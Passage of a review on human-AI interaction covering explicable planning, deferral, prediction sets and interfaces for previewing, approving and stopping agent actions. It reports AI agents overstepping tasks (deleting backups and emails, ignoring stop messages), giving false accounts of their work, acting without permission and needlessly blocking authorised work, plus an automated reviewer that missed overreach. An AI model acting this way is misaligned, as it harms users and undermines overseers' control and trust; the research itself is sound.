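The same idea applies to the order of steps in a task. Suppose a robot can build either a chair or a table from a pile of parts. If it fetches the tabletop first, its partner knows immediately that it is building a table, whereas starting with screws used in both would leave the partner waiting to find out. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes planners that limit how many goals are consistent with what the observer can see.

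### Matching expectations or explaining the difference

A plan can have an obvious goal and still puzzle people because they don't know why the agent chose it. One response, called explicable planning, is to stay close to the plan a person would expect. The agent chooses the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × distance(π, expected plan)

The weight α sets how much efficiency the agent will give up to avoid a surprise. Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine through a 100-metre main corridor or an 80-metre service corridor. The nurses expect it to use the main corridor because they think the service door is locked. If the designer sets α so that a surprise counts as 30 extra metres, the service corridor scores 110 and the main corridor 100, so the robot takes the longer main corridor on every trip.

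The alternative, model reconciliation, keeps the better plan and explains the difference between the person's model and the agent's. The planner looks for the smallest set of facts that would make its plan seem best to the person too. Here, the robot only needs to tell the person that the service door is now unlocked. The robot's model may also include the facts that a ward has moved and that its battery is new, but the explanation omits them because they don't affect the choice of route.

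Explaining takes some of the person's attention once, while matching expectations adds 20 metres to every trip. So explaining seems better for a lasting difference, if the person has time to listen. Matching may suit a rare trip or an emergency. If the main corridor is flooded, the robot can't do what the nurses expect, so explaining is the only option.

Both methods need an accurate model of what the person expects, which the HERB study suggests is hard to get even for a simple reach. Webb and colleagues' firefighting game partly tested explanation with people, and players who learned why the robot had refused regained nearly all their trust. But the researchers wrote the robot's message themselves, so the game didn't test whether a planner can find the right fact.

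Model reconciliation in its basic form also assumes that the agent's model is correct. But when the coding agents deleted the password backup, they were the ones missing a fact. An explanation before the deletion could still have helped, because the user could have objected. The method is also hard to apply to a language model, which has no explicit model of the task to compare with the user's.

Another approach is to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged and predict it. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) trains a separate model to predict an *Overcooked* agent's next moves and shows them to the human player as a trail of arrows. This could help with agents that weren't designed to be easy to understand. However, the player can't tell from arrows pointing to a pot why the agent is going there.

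### Teaching an agent by example

In interactive machine learning, users shape a system by giving it examples, looking at what it has learned, and giving more examples where it is wrong. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen described an early example, Crayons, in 2003. To teach Crayons to find hands in pictures, a user painted over a few hands. The program retrained, displayed its new guesses on the picture, and let the user paint over the mistakes.

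Letting users teach a system by example could make it easier to anticipate, because the system moves towards what the user expects and the user sees where it still fails. It may also suit cases like HERB's, where people disagree about what is natural, because each user can teach their own version. But if the system changes with every example, what the user has learned about it can go out of date, as it can after an update from the provider.

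Examples are also ambiguous. If a user stops an agent from deleting one backup, the agent might learn to leave that file alone, to keep all backups, or never to delete anything in that folder. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) tries to learn more from each correction by using its timing. It compares a robot arm's path with the smooth, direct path a person might expect from that point, and calculates how clearly the movement so far suggests the arm's goal. A user may correct the arm late only because they couldn't tell earlier where it was heading, so a late correction doesn't necessarily mean that the first part of the movement was right.

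Siu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning takes so long that it is almost never practical for people to give direct feedback throughout, so they looked for measures that predict people's preferences without asking them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers periodically record people playing with the latest agent, then update the model of human play that the agent trains with. This would capture how people adapt to the agent, which their original model could not do. Users of a finished product give far fewer examples, so an agent may do better to ask what a correction meant than to guess, if the answer is worth the interruption.

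## When should an AI system ask, defer or hand over?

A question is worth asking if the mistakes it prevents would cost more, on average, than the interruption. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this reasoning to software that has to guess what its user wants. In the simplest case, the calculation resembles the earlier one about checking an AI's report, but p is now the probability that the system has understood the user. L is the loss if it acts on a misunderstanding, and a is the cost of asking. The system should ask when

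(1 − p)L > a

Suppose an agent tidying a folder is about to remove a file that looks like rubbish. Answering a question would take the user one minute. If the agent would delete the file permanently and the user would need 200 minutes to recreate it, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 99.5% sure that the file is unwanted. If it would only move the file to a recycle bin, and the user could find and restore it in five minutes, it should ask when it is less than 80% sure. An agent that is 95% sure should therefore ask before permanently deleting the file, but can move it to the bin without asking.

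The rule fails when the agent misjudges p. An overconfident agent that puts p at 99.8% when it is really 95% will delete files without asking, which saves the user one minute per file but loses them ten minutes on average. An underconfident agent that puts p at 70% when it is really 95% will ask before moving a file to the bin, which takes a minute of the user's time to avoid an average loss of 15 seconds.

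It is also hard to check whether an agent meets a high threshold. An agent that misunderstands one request in 400 can delete the file without asking, while one that misunderstands one in 50 should ask. Yet both would probably complete a dozen tasks without a mistake, so a user couldn't tell them apart from those tasks alone.

Horvitz's program, LookOut, could also do nothing. It read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Suppose opening the calendar saves 10 seconds if the user wants it and wastes 5 if not, and asking takes 2 seconds. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 60%, and open the calendar if it is above 60%. If the user is absorbed in other work and an unwanted calendar would waste 15 seconds, the upper threshold rises to 87%.

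LookOut also limited the trouble its wrong guesses caused. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because Horvitz had found that people spent more time reading those before they turned to the calendar. If the user ignored its question, it withdrew.

### Learning to defer

An AI system that is unsure can also pass the whole case to a person, which is called deferral. In the traditional approach, rejection learning, the model defers any case where its confidence is too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) object in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores who receives the case. In their example, a model that screens for skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse at it, so deferring those cases would add errors.

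Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model to reduce the errors of the whole system. For each case, s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides:

system loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

Rejection learning puts a constant in place of the person's loss, which amounts to assuming that the person is equally good at every case.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that when all errors count equally, the best policy is to defer if the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. Suppose the model is right about 70% of unpigmented moles and the doctor about 60%, while for another condition the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 97%. The model should decide about the moles and defer on the other condition. A model that deferred whenever its confidence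 fell below 80% would instead defer on the moles and decide about the other condition.

To train such a model, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to its list of possible answers and minimise

−log P(correct answer) − m × log P(defer)

where m is 1 if the person got that training example right and 0 if not. The model therefore gains from deferring only on examples like those the person gets right. A further setting makes it pay less attention to those examples, so that a small model can concentrate on the cases where the person needs help.

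They tested the method on small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated person whose answers they drew from real people's labels.

| Who labels the images | Accuracy | Share left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 95.2% | 100% |
| Whichever of the two seems more likely to be right, by separate estimates | 95.1% | 21% |
| A model trained to defer | 96.3% | 48% |

Learning to defer gave the best accuracy, but it took more than twice as much of the person's time as comparing separate estimates. Whether the gain of 1.2 percentage points is worth the extra time depends on how serious an error is and how scarce the person's time is. The training counted only errors, though Mozannar and Sontag note that a designer can add a penalty for each case the person handles.

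Madras and colleagues also simulated their decision-makers. In one test, the simulated person had extra information but judged certain groups unreliably, and so was less accurate overall than the model. The best combinations of person and model still did better than either alone, because the model deferred mostly on the groups that the person judged well.

A system that defers to a fair person can still be unfair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when the system chose between them by comparing confidence. Their own method did not significantly reduce discrimination.

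Researchers have since extended learning to defer from one expert to several. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that training with the earlier formulas, including Mozannar and Sontag's, may fail to find a model that divides the work with the expert perfectly, even when such a model exists among the type being trained.

### Is the most accurate model the best teammate?

In many products the AI always gives an answer and the user decides whether to rely on it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that the most accurate model may be the wrong choice for these products. Suppose a user accepts the AI's confident answers and redoes the rest. One model is right in 90 cases out of 100 but confident in only 40. Another is right in 85 but confident in 70, and all its errors fall among the other 30. The less accurate model leaves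 the user 30 cases to redo instead of 60.

Bansal and colleagues give a team one point for a correct decision, take away β points for a wrong one, and charge λ points when the person does the work. If the person is right with probability h, they should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

h − λ ÷ (1 + β)

If the person is always right, and the team loses half a point when the person does the task and one point for a wrong answer, the person should accept the AI's answer only when its confidence is at least 75%. Below that threshold, the person ignores the AI's answer, so its accuracy makes no difference to the team. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise the team's expected points instead of the models' accuracy.

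On a dataset invented to illustrate the argument, the method made a simple model 16.5 percentage points less accurate but raised the team's actual score from 0.593 to 0.654 points per decision. On four real datasets about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the expected score, which depends on how confident the model is in the right answer, mostly rose, but the actual score fell on all four for both types of model tested. On one of the credit datasets, the retrained model was never confident enough for the person to rely on it, so the team's score fell from about 0.575 to 0.5, the score the person would have got without any AI.

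Bansal and colleagues make a good case that accuracy is the wrong target, but they didn't find a dependable way to train for the right one. They also didn't test any people, and instead assumed a user who knows exactly how far to trust the AI's confidence. The participants Biswas and colleagues studied revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy only half as much as the evidence warranted. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting every confident answer can be dangerous in practice, because a model may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

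### Offering a list of possible answers

A model can also show its uncertainty by giving the person a shortlist of possible answers, called a prediction set. The usual method, conformal prediction, sets the cutoff for the list using examples with known answers that weren't used to train the model. Suppose a designer wants the lists for photographs to include the right label 95% of the time, and the model gave the right label a score of at least 8% in 95% of those examples. The system then lists every label that scores at least 8% for each new photograph. A clear picture of a dog might produce only "dog", while a blurred one might produce "dog, wolf, fox".

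The method works even if the model's scores aren't true probabilities, which is useful because neural networks are often overconfident. But the 95% is an average, so the lists may be right less often for difficult photographs. The guarantee also no longer holds if new photographs differ from those in the batch.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested these lists on 450 people, who identified objects, emotions in online comments, or types of name. Some got no help, some always got the model's top three answers, and some got lists whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The two kinds of list included the right answer about equally often, but people were more accurate with the variable lists in all three tasks. For emotions, their accuracy was 59.1% with variable lists and 55.4% with the top three. The variable lists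 helped most when they contained a single answer. But the model's first choice alone was more accurate than the assisted people on both emotions (67.2%) and names.

Long lists are less helpful. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label images, choosing from 1,000 labels. On easy images, lists of possible labels (prediction sets) were no better than showing the model's top answer or top ten, and sometimes worse. The lists helped with some difficult images that the researchers had distorted with effects such as blur or frost. In one group of distorted images, where the lists averaged 30 labels, people were right 45.1% of the time with a list, 16.9% with only the model's top answer and 23.6% with no help. In another group, where the lists averaged 91 labels, people did about as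 well with a list (51.1%) as without one (52.2%).

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,751 participants, who were more accurate when they had to choose an answer from the system's list than when they could also choose one outside it. But when the list omits the right answer, this rule forces an error on someone who might have been right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to keep the frequency of such harm below a chosen limit, and finds a trade-off between accuracy and preventing harm. A hospital might accept lower average accuracy to avoid overruling doctors who were right.

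A list also leaves out how likely each answer is. A doctor who sees "benign, malignant" can't tell whether the odds are even or 20 to 1. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the related point that there is no well-defined best way for a person to use a prediction set.

### Do today's agents ask at the right times?

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests ten language models on 156 short scenarios involving files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Asking for permission and requesting a fact are separate options because an agent may know which file to delete and still need to check that the user wants it deleted.

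The scenarios include 48 matched pairs, each meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result. In Horvitz's rule, the first feature affects p and the other three affect L, so a model that uses both should change its decision in many of these pairs.

Three computer science students judged what the agent should do. The table compares each model's choices with the majority view.

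| Model | Acted when most judges would not | Did not act when most judges would |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% |
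| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Every model made both kinds of mistake, and nine of the ten were more prone to act when they should have held back. Pochampally cites two other 2026 benchmarks, AgentBoundary and SteerBench-Work, in which models often blocked work that the user had authorised. In AgentBoundary the blocked actions looked risky, whereas most of DelegationBench's actions are harmless in themselves. Models may therefore be responding more to signs of danger than to whether they have permission.

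Agreement with the judges was a poor measure of judgement. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for certain words, such as risky ones, and it agreed with the judges more often than eight of the models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), compared with 46% to 71% for the models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the judges most often of all, yet its rate of acting didn't change in any of the 12 pairs that varied the stakes.

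All ten models were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act when the user hadn't requested the action. The judges were more willing to act, and most of them would still have done so in 8 of those 12 scenarios. The models were 17 to 63 points less likely to act when the action was irreversible. However, 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also differed in another way, so those comparisons are imperfect.

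All the models asked less often when they had to do the work. In a follow-up, they received 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to question the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but it ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The cause is unclear because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways. For example, they didn't show the proposed action or mention permission. Even so, a developer who tests an agent only by asking what it would do may overestimate how often it will ask.

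When a model did ask, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then acted in 117 of the 120 cases where it had asked a simple permission question, but in only a third of the cases where it had asked about timing. "Yes" doesn't answer "Shall I send this now or tomorrow?", so a badly worded question can lead to a second interruption for the user.

The three models that Pochampally tested made the right decision at least 97% of the time when given an explicit written policy. Ordinary requests rarely come with such a policy, and people disagree about what it should be. The three judges all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so no single threshold would suit every user.

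### Can an agent tell how sure it is?

An agent needs a value for p to apply Horvitz's rule, but a language model doesn't supply one directly. It computes probabilities for the next token, and these depend on wording as well as meaning. Developers can ask the model to state its confidence, but such scores gave the quiz players little help.

Running a request several times can reveal some uncertainty, but not the errors that a model makes every time. In DelegationBench, the share of scenarios in which a model made the same choice in all five runs ranged from 53% to 94%. The choice may also depend on how the developer words the question. Switching between equivalent formats changed how often one model acted by 52.5 percentage points, though the change for Claude Opus 4.8 was only 4.2 points. An estimate of p that shifts by as much as 52.5 points with the format can't support a threshold of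 99.5%, or even 80%.

Whether an agent should ask also depends on what it is unsure about. Pochampally cites work by Suri and colleagues (2026) that distinguishes details the user left out from the model's own uncertainty. If a user asks for a table for dinner without saying how many people are coming, only the user knows the number. But the agent can look up whether the restaurant opens on Mondays without interrupting anyone.

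### What deferral assumes about the person

A question helps only if someone is there to answer it. The time lost by asking, a, includes any delay before the reply. If the user is in a meeting and the work has to wait 20 minutes, the threshold for the 200-minute loss falls from 99.5% to 90%, so the agent should guess more often even though a mistake would still lose 200 minutes. Horvitz's rule treats each request separately, but one event can make many systems uncertain at once, as the San Francisco blackout did to Waymo's cars. Designers therefore have to decide what a system does when nobody replies, because a car at a junction where the traffic lights are out can't simply withdraw as LookOut could.

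Deferring to a person also improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the system on the deferred cases. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, people working without help did worse on the items for which the model gave longer lists, so the same items tended to be hard for both. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time on the cases a model defers. If the model would have been right on 75% of those cases, deferring them makes the results worse.

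Learning to defer is meant to prevent this, but it needs records of how people decide each kind of case. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling records from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. A model trained on pooled records could still misjudge an unusually skilled doctor, or one whose skills have faded because the AI now handles the routine cases. Such records hardly exist for general-purpose agents. The user's competence also depends on the question. Users are the best judges of whether they still want a file, but many would be worse than the agent at judging whether a database command is safe.

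Taking over a task takes a person longer than answering a question, because they have to understand the situation first. A system should therefore hand over only if it can detect trouble early enough for the person to prepare. Air France 447's autopilot handed control to its crew without warning. A system that can't give enough warning needs a safe state it can reach by itself. A coding agent can often just stop, as long as it stops before a step it can't reverse.

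## Which interface controls help people foresee, stop and undo actions?

In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, grouped by when they apply: at first use, during normal use, when the system is wrong, and over time. The guidelines suit AI that produces something and lets the user decide what to do with it. If an email program suggests a bad reply, for example, the user can ignore it.

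An agent may send a reply before its user has seen it. People also need to keep finding out what an agent can do while it works, so *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which adapts the four stages to agents, merges the first two.

The paper concludes from its 695 incidents that interfaces let people hand over authority but gave them almost no way to limit it. When a company could limit its product, it usually had to do so for everyone. For example, Figma switched off its Make Design tool, and Microsoft capped the length of Bing chats. Users who regained control generally did so from outside the product, through an administrator or a second device.

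### Agreeing on a plan

In co-planning, the user and the agent agree on a list of steps before the agent acts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Microsoft prototype that works this way. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan in ordinary sentences. The user can edit the plan directly or change it by sending a message, and the agent does not act until the user accepts it.

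Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the plan starts with a search on Amazon. If they know that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger, they can correct that step. The agent would have had no reason to ask about it, because the request was clear.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) tested a more flexible version for scientists, which puts the plan inside the researcher's project document. The researcher can assign each step to the agent or keep it, run the steps one at a time or all together, and correct a step's result before the next step uses it. Sixteen researchers each worked on two unfinished questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one with a chat window that ran the same agent.

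Participants rated how easily they could steer the agent on a five-point scale. The median was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat. Ratings of ease of use and general usefulness didn't differ significantly between the two. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed (32.6%) and reassigned 15. Many ran the plan one step at a time, and two of them checked the agent's list of papers before letting it continue.

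Participants spent 34% of the session inspecting output when using Cocoa, compared with 54% when using chat. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from passive reading to active steering, but it could also mean that people checked less. Neither the ratings nor the timings show whether participants caught more of the agent's mistakes. The chat version had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of correcting results along the way.

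Developers' data suggest that people read plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Plans probably need changing more often than routine commands, which would explain some of the gap.

A shared plan mainly prevents surprises that come from a misread request, and does less to stop an agent from departing from a plan it agreed to. Reviewing plans also takes time. One Reddit user spent a long time on a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when one already existed. For vague or consequential tasks, *Babysitting AI Agents* recommends a "dry run" that previews the whole job so the user can refine it before anything happens, but it doesn't build or test one.

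### Seeing an action before it happens

A preview shows the user a specific action, such as the text of an email, just before the agent takes it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied what happens without one. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internships, planning two days of work, and checking which version of an assignment to submit.

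The agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students commented on this when asked what was most confusing or risky about the task. They rated their trust in the agent at 3.10 out of 5 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email and no higher than 2.85 for anything else.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval. One student admitted telling the agent to send an email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case the student wanted to add or remove something. The student gave that instruction before the email existed, so it didn't amount to approval of the text.

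High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. A student could lose marks by submitting the wrong assignment, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting. The email reached another person and couldn't be recalled, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which mattered more. The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five results (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), so its quality may explain some of the lost trust.

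Pochampally and colleagues propose a draft window for outgoing messages and a marked-up comparison for changed files. When choosing safeguards, 15 of the students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. But none of the students used a preview, so the study can't show whether they would have spotted a mistake in one.

### Permission rules written in advance

Users can also set rules before the agent starts, such as never letting it spend money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment from August 2026 with 113 US adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, an airport trip and follow-up work. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, posting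 publicly that the user was travelling, or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

One group approved or refused every action. For another group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The remaining group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

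| | Approved every action | AI reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the AI-reviewed group was 14.5 points but was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through. Writing rules reduced the number of requests but didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

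The rules left most decisions to the participants. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". This group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Protection was weak because participants approved so many of the actions they were asked about. If they had refused these as often as the people who reviewed every action individually, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than those people did.

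It isn't clear why they approved so much. The strictest participants may have chosen "never", leaving more lenient people to answer the requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because even if participants would have refused every action they weren't asked about, the approval rate would have been 54%, still well above 40.3%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already protected themselves. All three groups reported similarly high control, although one had blocked much less.

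Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. The experiment counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant welcomed it, and 88% of those asked to approve every action agreed to a phone call to confirm the flight. But participants in the rules group also approved overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take, in 24 of the 56 cases where they were asked.

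The session was a simulation lasting about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at risk. The researcher also recruited extra people for the rules group alone, which weakens the random assignment. Only 16 of the original participants wrote rules, and the gap between them and those who approved every action was even larger, at 25.0 points.

A better interface might show people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them. It might also learn their habits and suggest narrower rules, for instance by offering to allow all messages to a colleague after they have approved several. The experiment didn't test these ideas, but its results are a reason to try them. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no legitimate actions, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that every attempt would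 be overreach.

Rules also need software to enforce them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that a prohibition typed into a chat is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. Software outside the agent can block an action, but it first has to recognise what the action does. The permission study tested an AI classifier that sorts tools into categories based on their descriptions. With simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it should have let through.

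### Why people approve almost everything

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this isn't necessarily careless. To test people's attention, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

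In the permission experiment, people who had to approve or refuse every action did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Seven of their 18 requests deserved a refusal, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. The permission experiment also described each action in plain language. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would.

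Approving each action is also harder than it looks. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person has to remember the agent's plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee what the next step might cause, while doing their own work. A request to run a single command shows little of this information. A plan shows more of it at once, which may be another reason users reject plans more often.

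On several of its plans, Anthropic now replaces most permission requests with an automated reviewer by default. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. Anthropic sells the product and published the test to explain the change, but it has also published less flattering results. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, mostly because the reviewer took something the user had said as consent to more than the user meant.

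Automated review can reduce the number of permission requests, but it can't make people answer the remaining ones well. In the permission experiment, the AI reviewer referred every overreach action to the participants, who still approved 46% of them.

### Following and interrupting the work

Many agents show a log of everything they do, but these logs are hard to use because they are long, grow quickly and list actions in the order they happened. Someone who sees that the agent deleted a file still has to work out which part of the job the deletion belonged to and whether it made sense. Mitchell and colleagues add that some apparently simple questions, such as why the agent changed its plan, may be impossible to answer in practice.

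*Babysitting AI Agents* recommends organising the display by goals and sub-goals and alerting the user when the work departs from their request. The user would then oversee changes to the job instead of approving each action. Magentic-UI does part of this by listing the agent's actions under a heading for each step of the plan, with a progress bar to show how many steps are complete. If the bar stops while the agent keeps working, the agent may be stuck in a loop, the most common complaint on Reddit. The interface hides the details of each step once that step is finished, which keeps the screen readable but could also hide a harmful action.

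Magentic-UI's users can pause the agent at any point, change the remaining steps or take over its web browser. If the agent is booking a shuttle, for example, the user can pick a different seat and then let it continue. If the user doesn't tell the agent what they changed, it may act on outdated information about the page. Pausing also lets the user redirect the agent when circumstances change halfway through a job, without losing the work it has done.

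Experienced users seem to rely more on interrupting than on approving. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code, in which new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. With experience, that share rises to over 40%, and the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may interrupt more because they are learning when to step in, or because they give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often. Interrupting can't help if nobody is watching or if the harm happens too quickly, as at PocketOS, where it took nine seconds.

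A stop control has to work even when the agent is misbehaving. Yue's typed messages didn't stop OpenClaw, which suggests that a stop button should halt the software that carries out the agent's actions, without relying on the model to follow a message. The button should also be where people give instructions, since users in the incidents searched for another way to regain control.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. An Australian telecoms company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and halting it would not have brought back those already on the road. For reversible actions, the permission study suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A user who misses the countdown can still undo the action afterwards.

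### Checking and undoing

After an agent finishes a job, users often have only its own account of what it did, and that account may be false. *Babysitting AI Agents* recommends that the system supply evidence, such as screenshots or a short video replay. Magentic-UI lets users open each step to see the actions behind it. They can also ask the agent follow-up questions, but its answers may be no more reliable than its original account.

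Some users already check for themselves what an agent has changed. In the survey for *Babysitting AI Agents*, one participant described an agent that had gone beyond its task. The participant compared the files before and after, discarded all the changes and redid the repair by hand. The participant now makes this comparison before accepting any work, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

A record of changes also exposes side effects. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without telling them. A running list of the files it opened or changed would have shown them this without requiring their approval, though the researchers warn that people may ignore a list with too much detail.

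Survey participants most often proposed preventing repeat failures by giving the agent better instructions, which made up 36% of their longer-term remedies. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one favoured instructions and manual checks. Instructions are quick to write but are a weak safeguard, because agents often break them.

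Undo can help with a surprise that nobody predicted, if someone notices in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* argues that designers can't just add it afterwards, because it depends on what the action leaves intact. An undo button can't restore a database if the agent has deleted the backups too. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which actions an agent may take. They could let it move files to a recycle bin but not empty the bin, or hold its outgoing emails for ten minutes. Nothing similar would help the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list, because the queue had moved on. An agent should need explicit approval for such actions, or be unable to take them at all.

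Few of these recommendations have been tested directly. Feng and colleagues tested shared planning, and the permission experiment tested limits set in advance, but only the second study counted how many unwanted actions people stopped. Neither *Babysitting AI Agents* nor *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* tests its proposals with users. The latter does suggest keeping the model and the task the same, changing only the controls, and recording whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure, and who else it harmed. To test email previews, for example, researchers could plant mistakes in some drafts, show a preview to half the users, and count how many faulty emails each group sent.

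## What is traded off between expected and unexpected behaviour?

Previews, permission requests and shared plans take time on every task, including the many in which the AI does what its user expected. Designers must therefore decide how much speed to give up on routine tasks in order to handle the occasional surprise. They face similar choices about how much to automate, when to replace a model with a better one, and how far to let a system adapt to its user.

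### Does more automation make failures worse?

Human factors researchers have argued for over a decade about whether the automation that helps people most when it works normally also leaves them worst off when it fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so they ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a statistic for how well two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1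 if it falls with every step, and about 0 if there is no trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These averages support the lumberjack effect but show only its direction. A tau of −0.34 could come from failures that delay a task by a few seconds or from failures that kill someone, so a designer can't weigh it against the time saved on ordinary days. Also, most participants were students.

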